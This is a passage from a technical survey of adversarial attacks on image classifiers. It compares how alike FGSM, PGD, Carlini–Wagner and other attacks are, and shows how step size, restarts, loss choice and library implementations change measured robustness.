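| Specific to each model, no attack part | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Tiny common part ($C = 0.0022$), no attack part | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Equal common and attack parts ($C = S = 0.2$) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Observed by Menn and colleagues | 0.13–0.31 | 0.40–0.58 | 0.43–0.64 | not measured |

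The results from averages are therefore consistent with a lasting attack-specific part, perhaps as large as the common one. If there were only a tiny common part, adding ten noisy copies of the photograph per model should have raised the similarity to about 0.9, but it hardly rose. This is only weak evidence for the mixture with a large attack-specific part, because the prediction assumes that the noise in the perturbation is new for each copy. An attack on a slightly altered photograph may produce nearly the same perturbation, including whatever is peculiar to that attack on that model.

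The missing test would split the 270 models into two halves and compare the same attack's averages over the two halves. The two mixtures that fit the observed averages predict 0.23 and 0.99 for this comparison.

The assumption that the 270 models are independent is also doubtful. Many of the networks have related architectures, and Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations vary in size, so the largest ones can dominate an average. If the 270 models behaved like only four independent ones, a similarity of 0.2 common to all of them would also rise to just 0.5, even with no attack-specific part. That would be an extreme loss of independence, but a milder one would still make the attack-specific part look larger than it is.

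### Equal damage to one model, unequal transfer

Similar losses are weak evidence that two perturbations are alike, partly because some attacks reach similar losses by design. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (with $\kappa = 0$) both end near the decision boundary. If only two classes have non-negligible probability there, the loss is about the same wherever the attacks cross the boundary.

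Success rates on a single model can also hide large differences. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*, attacked the network Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the perturbed images on other networks. Their own attack adds random noise to 30 copies of the current image at each step, computes the gradient for each copy and adds up the signs:

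$$g = \sum_{j=1}^{30} \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k + \xi_j, y)\big).$$

It then follows $g$ instead of a single gradient. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had earlier averaged the gradients themselves, also to remove local fluctuations that might not carry over to another model. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified. "Momentum" means the attack also accumulates its earlier gradients.

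| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 4.5 |
| BIM | 99.9 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| PGD | 99.5 | 17.3 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| BIM with momentum | 100 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 6.8 |
| BIM with momentum and summed signs | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 26.5 |

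The last five attacks succeed almost equally often on Inception-v3, but on Inception-v4 the most transferable attack succeeds more than four times as often as PGD. FGSM is the least effective attack on Inception-v3 but transfers better than PGD. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated steps overfit a perturbation to the model under attack.

Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between perturbations that the same attack made for four different networks. It was generally higher for attacks with summed signs than for the others. In the simple model's terms, the choice of attack seems to change how much of a perturbation is common to all models and how much is specific to one. If so, the perturbations from two attacks on one model could have a similarity of 0.2 for different reasons, depending on the pair of attacks.

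*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also measured the effect inside the network, using the cosine similarity between the activations for original and attacked images. The similarity fell from layer to layer. In the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it dropped to nearly 0.2 for BIM and PGD, while the Carlini–Wagner attack typically changed the activations less. An adversarial patch resembled BIM and PGD in the early layers but ended at about the same level as Carlini–Wagner, so whether it counts as similar to PGD depends on the layer. Two attacks with equal values may still change the activations in different ways, because the measure only captures how far each attack moves them from the original.

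Measures of perturbation size and image quality are no better at predicting which attacks will behave alike. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) ran 12 attacks with many settings against two networks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images, and described each perturbation with 12 such measures, including the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They then looked for attacks that had similar measurements, similar success rates and similar chances of being caught by two detectors.

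The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, which both use only predicted labels, were the only pair with similar measurements on both networks. FGSM and BIM formed a group on one network but were far apart on the other. ZOO's measurements were close to DeepFool's, although ZOO minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that such similarities don't justify leaving attacks out of a test.

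The attacks' settings probably account for some of the differences. PGD's budgets went up to 10, while BIM's stopped at 0.1. The two detectors caught 99% and 100% of the PGD images, but only 63% and 65% of the BIM images. The two algorithms are nearly the same, so PGD's larger budgets are the most likely explanation.

### Whether attacks produce the same wrong label

Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, directly compared the wrong labels that attacks produced. They ran 16 untargeted gradient attacks against four ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs, producing 64 perturbed versions of each photograph. For a photograph of a pair of jeans, the networks labelled 63 of the 64 versions "miniskirt" and the other "hoopskirt". For two other photographs, the most common label appeared only 12 and 13 times.

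The model influenced the label more than the attack did. For a given photograph, many or all of the 16 attacks usually produced the same label on the same model, while the same attack tended to produce different labels across the four models. This comparison favours agreement between attacks, because ten of the 16 were versions or close relatives of FGSM, BIM or PGD, while the four models had quite different architectures. Jung and colleagues suggest that the attacks may behave alike because they all use gradients.

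For each pair of attacks on each model, they also counted how many of the 1,000 labels matched. The highest counts were for closely related attacks, and the lowest mostly involved FGSM or the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and follows the decision boundary towards the original:

| Model | Attacks | Matching labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | BIM (ℓ1) and BIM (ℓ2) | 973 |
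| MobileNet | PGD (ℓ1) and BIM (ℓ1) | 933 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD (ℓ1) and PGD (ℓ2) | 904 |
| Inception-v3 | PGD (ℓ∞) and FGSM (ℓ∞) | 363 |
| Inception-v3 | Brendel–Bethge (ℓ1) and BIM (ℓ∞) | 280 |
| VGG-16 | Brendel–Bethge (ℓ1) and FGSM (ℓ∞) | 274 |

Failed attacks partly explain some of the low counts of matching labels. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on only 663 photographs under ℓ∞, and PGD's label matched FGSM's on about 55% of those. Failed attacks explain much less of the lowest count, which was for VGG-16. Both attacks fooled that model on at least 923 photographs, and their labels matched on at most 30% of those.

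Even unrelated attacks would sometimes produce the same wrong label, because that label is usually a class the model already ranked highly. In 52.2% of the 64,000 cases, it was the class ranked second on the original photograph. The classes ranked third, fourth and fifth accounted for another 12.2%, 5.8% and 3.4%. If two attacks produced labels independently with these frequencies, the labels would match on about 29% of photographs ($0.522^2 + 0.122^2 + 0.058^2 + 0.034^2$). This is only a rough baseline, because the frequencies are averages over all the attacks and models, and some photographs have a much clearer runner-up than others.

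The 90% agreement between closely related attacks is well above that baseline, but the 27% to 36% agreement between the least similar pairs is about what the model's own ranking of the classes would produce. A shared wrong label is therefore weak evidence that two attacks changed the same features. They may have lowered the correct class's score in different ways, leaving the same second-ranked class with the highest score.

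### What people can see

Judging similarity by visible content gives yet another answer. VGG-16 could not recognise the object in Menn and colleagues' single-model perturbations for ImageNet, although the cosine similarities between attacks were far above chance. The averaged perturbations were recognisable for all three main attacks, even though they were not nearly identical.

The amount of visible content also depended on the attack when the images were smaller. On CIFAR-10, four test networks identified the object from 63% of the averaged BIM perturbations, 46% of the Carlini–Wagner ones and 21% of the DeepFool ones, compared with 9% to 10% for perturbations made for one model. On MNIST, DeepFool's averaged perturbations were the most recognisable, at 68%, compared with 17% for those made for one model.

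These percentages depend on whether a person or a model identifies the object. People recognised the averaged BIM perturbations on ImageNet more often than VGG-16 did, probably because VGG-16 had learned from photographs, not perturbations. The percentages also measure only whether each perturbation shows the right object, so two attacks could in principle score the same while showing different parts of it. For example, one attack might change mostly a dog's face, as in one of Menn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, and another its legs.

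### When FGSM and PGD agree

The model also affects how similar two attacks are. If the loss gradient is constant throughout the allowed region, FGSM finds the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation, so PGD can't improve on it. The more the gradient changes within the region, the more the two attacks can differ.

Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less computation than with PGD because it needs one attack step per image instead of several. But it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly becomes very good at resisting FGSM and loses its resistance to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed this in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

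They also tracked gradient alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed region around it. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass, and the similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the two attacks began to differ in direction and in the loss they caused at the same time.

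In a small network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to one filter that had learned to amplify fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify any such filter in deep networks, but a training penalty that kept the gradients aligned prevented the collapse there too.

They also trained networks on PGD perturbations after increasing every change to the full budget, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. Although the sizes of the changes could help a classifier tell FGSM from PGD, what the model learned here depended on the search for the right signs and not on those sizes.

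*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed the collapse more closely by saving a network's weights every 100 training batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00 and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the same network's weights kept its PGD accuracy at 44–46% and its similarity at 0.75–0.83 throughout. The attacks, data and architecture were the same, so the difference in agreement came from the weights.

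With more frequent checkpoints and three training runs, Pan found that the similarity declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Smoothing the curves may have made this decline look somewhat longer. Testing only with three-step PGD, a weak form of the attack, would have made the model seem to be growing more robust, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model.

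Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar early warning by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step. In one run, the similarity between these gradients began to drop at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. After a collapse, even FGSM with a different step size could break the model. A network trained with steps of 8/255 had unexpectedly high accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the model had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes, leaving weak spots between them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise describes the collapse as overfitting to the attack used in training and relates it to backdoors, where a model learns to respond to a planted trigger.

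Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, proposed using the similarity between FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations as a cheap test for gradient masking. Gomes measured it on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, including these (all at a budget of 8/255):

| Network | FGSM–PGD cosine similarity | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD | 0.72 | 35.0% | 29.5% |
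| Trained on FGSM, no collapse | 0.70 | 33.5% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM, after collapse | 0.07 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained to have small gradients | 0.58 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 passes | 0.29 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 passes | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% |

The test clearly separates the collapsed network from the other adversarially trained ones. In the networks that Gomes identified as masking their gradients, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell, so a single long step overshot the points where the loss was high. Two published defences with signs of masking had similarities of 0.45 and 0.48, while the other nine scored between 0.65 and 0.77.

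A low value doesn't prove that a defence is masking its gradients, though, since ordinary networks with no defence score just as low. The value also depends on the architecture and the budget. For the PGD-trained network in the table, it fell from 0.72 to 0.58 when the budget doubled. Gomes therefore recommends first measuring a network of the same architecture that is known to be robust.

A high similarity also does not show that a model is robust. FGSM and a well-run PGD attack find the same ℓ∞ perturbation on a two-class linear model with nonzero weights, but such a model can be very easy to fool, as Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression was. The network trained to have small gradients is a less extreme case. Its similarity was 0.58, well above that of either ordinary network, but PGD still reduced its accuracy to 4.5%.

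## How attack settings and code change the measured robustness

FGSM's only setting is its budget, but PGD also requires choosing a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts, a loss, and a rule for turning gradients into steps. So two researchers can both report a model's accuracy under PGD after running quite different attacks. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues wrote that a popular combination was cross-entropy loss, the sign of the gradient, and a fixed step size of about a tenth of the budget. This combination often gave reasonable results, but over a year of tests on four image datasets, they found better settings for every model they tried.

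How much tuning strengthened PGD depended on the model. With the numbers of steps and restarts unchanged, tuning lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network from 89.62% to 89.03%, and that of their CIFAR-10 network only from 45.21% to 45.18%. The drop was larger for a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its published robust accuracy, measured with a 1,000-step attack, was 56.53%. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD gave 54.05% with the same total number of steps, split into 20 runs of 50.

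### Step size

Under ℓ∞, one PGD step changes each pixel value by at most the step size $\alpha$, so $K$ steps from the original image change it by at most $K\alpha$. Ten steps of 0.5/255 can therefore change a value by at most 5/255. If the budget is 8/255, the robust accuracy reported for 8/255 was measured with perturbations no larger than 5/255. On a linear model, this attack would change the score by 62.5% of what FGSM achieves with a single step of 8/255.

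A random start doesn't solve the problem. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss, and the value starts at a random point within 8/255 of the original. Ten steps bring it to the upper limit only if it starts at least 3/255 above the original, which happens 31% of the time. On average it ends 4.2/255 above the original, less than the 5/255 it would reach without the random start. $K\alpha$ must be at least twice the budget for the value to reach either limit from any starting point.

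Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, probably ran into this problem with security data. They trained a small neural network to detect attacks in UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic records with 43 numeric features, and found that PGD was weaker than FGSM. This is suspicious because PGD is an iterative refinement of FGSM. Carlini and colleagues list this result among the signs that someone has applied the iterative attack incorrectly.

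To find the cause, Rajhans and Khawarev ran PGD with ten steps and five different step sizes. They had rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.3 allows changes of 0.3 standard deviations. They summarised the results with a robustness index, which is the average accuracy over all budgets up to 0.30:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

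They estimated the integral from the accuracy at zero and at nine evenly spaced budgets. The middle two columns of the table were calculated on the assumption that PGD started from the original record.

| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Budgets the attack can use in full | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The whole budget | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
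| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at exactly the three step sizes that could not cover the larger budgets, and stronger at the other two.

Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, arguing that clipping keeps PGD away from the edge of the region when the budget is small, and that ten steps of 0.01 are enough for a budget of 0.30. But clipping a value that has gone too far leaves it on the edge, and ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10. They also call the effect specific to rescaled tabular data, although the arithmetic is the same for images. They propose setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, which lets PGD reach the edge only if the sign of the gradient never changes on the way.

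Steps can also be too long. If the step size is at least twice the budget, each step moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, so the attack rarely tests values in between. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a smaller step if the loss doesn't improve fairly steadily during the attack.

### Number of steps

An attack needs more steps when the budget is larger and fewer when each step is longer. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, although one evaluation had needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. Doubling would expose the problem in the pixel example, because twenty steps of 0.5/255 can reach the full 8/255.

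Doubling the steps does not reveal a weak attack if the attack has no useful direction to follow. Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on a set of phishing web addresses. The model's output stays constant over small regions and then jumps, so ZOO, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the input, mostly measures zero. Raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left the robustness index at 0.920. ZOO would have passed the doubling test, yet the Square attack lowered the index to 0.362 on a larger sample of the same data.

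An attack can also stop improving with more steps because each run has settled on a local maximum of the loss. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on shrunken ImageNet photographs and then briefly on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 of the test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

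With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the choice of images may account for part of the fall. The result still matters for Hendrycks and colleagues' main claim, that pretraining makes networks more robust, because their network's lead over Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% shrank from 11.6 points to 7.1. Since the 45.8% came from a 20-step attack, the lead in a fair comparison would probably be between 7.1 and 11.6 points.

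### Restarts and the case of logit pairing

If an attack succeeds on an image from only one random start in 1,000, a single run almost always fails, but 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one success. Restarts therefore help most on images where few starting points lead to an error. Carlini and colleagues reported that at least ten random starts had proved effective in earlier work. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

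The defences known as logit pairing show how far these settings can change a conclusion. Kannan and colleagues proposed them in 2018. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to different images, logit squeezing penalises large logits, and adversarial logit pairing encourages similar logits for an image and its perturbed version. The first two were attractive because they were much cheaper than adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested these defences with PGD under several settings, using 1,000 images from each dataset:

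| Model | Default PGD, one run | More and longer steps, one run | The same with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (Kannan and colleagues' own model) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
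| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the perturbation budget was 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55, and the stronger one took 200 steps of 50, with up to 10,000 restarts. On the other two datasets, the budget was 16. The default attack took 10 steps of 2, and the stronger one took 400 steps of 4, with up to 100 restarts. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

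On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked clearly more robust than adversarial training under the default attack settings, but adversarial training was ahead under the strongest settings. The ranking also reversed on Tiny ImageNet. A weak attack can miss far more adversarial perturbations on one model than on another, so using the same attack on every model does not make the comparison fair.

PGD had enough steps to use the full budget in these tests. Forty steps of 2.55 add up to 102, above the limit of 76.5, and ten steps of 2 add up to 20, above the limit of 16. Mosbach and colleagues traced the results to logit pairing, which had distorted the loss around each image and produced many local maxima where PGD could get stuck. They ran 10,000 restarts on single MNIST images against the network with clean logit pairing. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee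 an error, so an evaluator who ran PGD once would probably have counted those images as robust. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had seen tightly clustered losses.

Changing PGD's settings lowered measured accuracy more than switching to another algorithm did. On MNIST, a single run of SPSA, which uses estimated gradients, left accuracy at 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing. Both figures are lower than under default PGD but much higher than under PGD with longer steps and restarts. Comparing SPSA only with default PGD would have made SPSA look like the stronger algorithm, although PGD was stronger with better settings.

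Adversarial logit pairing held up better on MNIST, but its apparent benefit there also depended on the attack settings. Combined with full adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6% under default PGD. With 10,000 restarts, that benefit disappeared: the combination scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% for adversarial training alone. The difference is only 23 images, so it doesn't establish that pairing did harm.

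*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) measured the value of tuning and repetition more systematically. It introduced the Brendel–Bethge attack and compared it with PGD and Carlini–Wagner on six models. The reference result was the best perturbation found for each image across eight settings with five runs each. Using one setting instead of eight made all three attacks about 4% worse. Also cutting the five runs to one made them roughly 15% to 19% worse than the reference, so repeating the attack helped more than trying other settings, provided the one setting was a good one.

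Some attacks were more sensitive to bad settings than others. Carlini–Wagner did a further 16% worse when it had to use the same setting for every model, and almost 50% worse when its learning rate, which controls the length of its steps, was off by a factor of ten. The Brendel–Bethge attack did less than 15% worse when its main setting was off by a factor of 100. PGD was less sensitive than Carlini–Wagner but did much worse when its steps were too small, as expected from the arithmetic above.

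Tuning can't always make up for the choice of algorithm. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues tuned Carlini–Wagner over as many as 96 settings, and the median ℓ2 size of its perturbations was still 3.24, compared with 1.15 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. Someone who relied on the tuned Carlini–Wagner attack would have thought the network almost three times as robust as it was. On the CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks' medians were nearly the same, at 0.75 and 0.72.

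### Loss function

Cross-entropy takes every class into account. Its gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability, although the attack needs only one of them to overtake the correct class. It also depends on the scale of the logits, which is why PGD failed on the overconfident network that Croce and Hein examined. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as an alternative:

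$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator compares the correct class with its strongest rival, and the denominator cancels the scale. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.4, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.13 to a number that a computer may round to zero.

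Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, measured the effect of the loss on recent robust networks. They used APGD, which adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps. These are the robust accuracies of networks with the same architecture at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
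|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered accuracy by about two points on the datasets with ten classes and by four to five points on those with 100 or 200. One likely reason is that cross-entropy spreads the attack over more competing classes when there are more classes, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The choice of loss also mattered less under ℓ2. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, accuracy was 84.45% with cross-entropy and 83.63% with targeted DLR.

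The targeted version is slow because it runs the attack separately against several wrong classes. On the CIFAR-10 network it took 1,938 seconds, compared with 275 for the hybrid. The hybrid initialises the attack with cross-entropy, takes a few steps away from an unlikely class, and then switches to DLR. Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy gave 69.55%, only slightly better than cross-entropy alone, so the order matters. *Alternating Objectives*, from 2022, had already proposed switching losses during a PGD run and treating the loss as one more setting to tune, because no single loss works equally well on all robust models.

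Changing an attack's loss can change whether one defence looks better than another. Gowal and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks by Xie and colleagues, one standard and one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal activations. The network with the extra layers appeared more robust under ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255, but the two were about equal under Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack.

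The extra layers may have reduced the number of wrong classes an attack could reach, without protecting more images. Ordinary PGD would then move toward an unreachable class more often, as in Gowal and colleagues' three-class example, and so make the network look more robust than it was. Xie and colleagues tested their networks against randomly chosen target classes, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this.

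### One attack, many implementations

Researchers often take attacks from software libraries, which may give the same attack different default settings or different code. In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues investigated how much these differences matter. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. The attacks were untargeted and used their default settings, apart from a few changes to fit the test.

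Every attack had the same limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes together. A PGD step uses one of each, so the limit allows 1,000 steps. When an attack ran out of passes, the benchmark stopped it and kept the smallest successful perturbation the attack had found, even if the attack's own code would have returned the last one. Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize perturbation size, so Cinà and colleagues searched over perturbation budgets to find the smallest one at which each attack succeeded.

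To score an attack, they start from its curve of robust accuracy $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ against the budget and compute the area under it:

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

A stronger attack has a smaller area. They compare it with an imaginary best attack, $a^*$, which uses the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. The upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which $a^*$ brings accuracy to zero. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unperturbed images, the attack's optimality on one model is

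$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}} .$$

An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ and 1 if it matches $a^*$. Its global optimality is the average of these scores over all the models, given here as a percentage.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 1, 2 and 4. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, and the area for the best attack is $1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = 2.33$. An attack that finds perturbations of sizes 1, 3 and 4 has an area of 2.67. Its optimality is $(4 - 2.67)/(4 - 2.33)$, or 80%.

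These were the two highest-scoring attacks for each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

σ-zero, FMN and DDN are minimum-norm attacks, and PDPGD is a gradient attack that adjusts the balance between causing an error and keeping the perturbation small.

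The leading attacks had similar scores except under ℓ0, which supports the view that strong attacks do about equal damage. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five scored between 90.8 and 92.9. But all five fell at least seven points short of the combined result, so no single attack found the smallest perturbation for every image. Cinà and colleagues also conclude that combining attacks can improve an evaluation.

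The gaps between versions of one attack were much wider. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD and the one in AdvLib both scored 90.9, while the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points, which is five in the Toolbox version and one in the other two. The extra runs used up passes at each budget, so the benchmark stopped the attack before it could try smaller budgets.

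Here restarts made an attack look weak, although they had earlier exposed the weakness of logit pairing. The score of 26 was measured with five restarts under a strict limit on computation, and the same code might do as well as the original with more passes or with the default changed. Under ℓ∞, the same version of APGD scored 77.5, compared with 97.5 for the original. That gap is larger than the gap between first and fifth place in the ℓ∞ ranking (97.6 and 90.8), so choosing the wrong library could lower the score more than choosing the fifth-best attack.

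On ImageNet under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97 and the original scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, whereas the original used cross-entropy. The loss may well be the main cause, but they didn't run the two versions with the same loss. The two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10, and in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, changing the loss moved robust accuracy by two to five points. Those tests used a single budget on other networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 58-point gap on ImageNet suggests that something else may have contributed.

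Inefficient code also lowered some scores. Some versions of Carlini–Wagner and of FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. This takes two backward passes when one would be enough, so the attack can take fewer steps within the limit. EAD, a relative of Carlini–Wagner for ℓ1, scored 70 in the Foolbox library and 53.3 in the Toolbox, whose version made about five backward passes for every forward pass.

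Some attack implementations contain errors. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes while bringing an image back into the allowed region, and the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool can fail on a whole batch because of one label.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image, so failures suggest that it isn't working properly. The Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2 and ranked among the five worst implementations, although it had beaten tuned rivals in Brendel and colleagues' experiments. Its low rank is therefore probably due more to how it ran in the benchmark than to the method itself.

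Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient or use only its direction, so that a very small gradient doesn't lead to a very small step. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Adam and momentum were less common among the best attacks, although Gowal and colleagues had found Adam the most consistent choice for PGD. The attacks differ in many ways, so these patterns don't establish how much each feature contributes.

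An optimality score depends on the other attacks in the comparison. In the example with three images, suppose a new attack fools the model on the second image with a perturbation of size 1 instead of 2. The older attack's optimality then falls from 80% to 67%, although its perturbations haven't changed. The CIFAR-10 comparison included 42 implementations for ℓ2 but only six for ℓ0. σ-zero's score of 98.4 therefore means that it found nearly all the smallest perturbations among those six, and the true minimum could be lower.

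AttackBench shares some authors with σ-zero, DDN and AdvLib, all of which did well. Giving every attack the same limit on passes guards against some kinds of favouritism, but running attacks at their default settings still favours those whose defaults happen to suit the test. The score also averages over all perturbation budgets, so it can hide cases where one attack is stronger at small budgets and another at large ones.

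## How the choice of norm and budget changes the result

More steps, more restarts or better code help an attack search the same set of allowed perturbations more thoroughly. If evaluators keep the attack's best result for each image, a better search can only lower the measured robust accuracy, bringing it closer to the true value. Changing the norm or budget changes the set of allowed perturbations, so the true value can change too. A larger budget in the same norm can only lower the true value, because the larger set contains the smaller one, but switching norms can move it either way. If a model has 70% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and 40% under ℓ2, the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one is an overestimate, because the two measure robustness to different sets of perturbations.

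### Budgets in different norms

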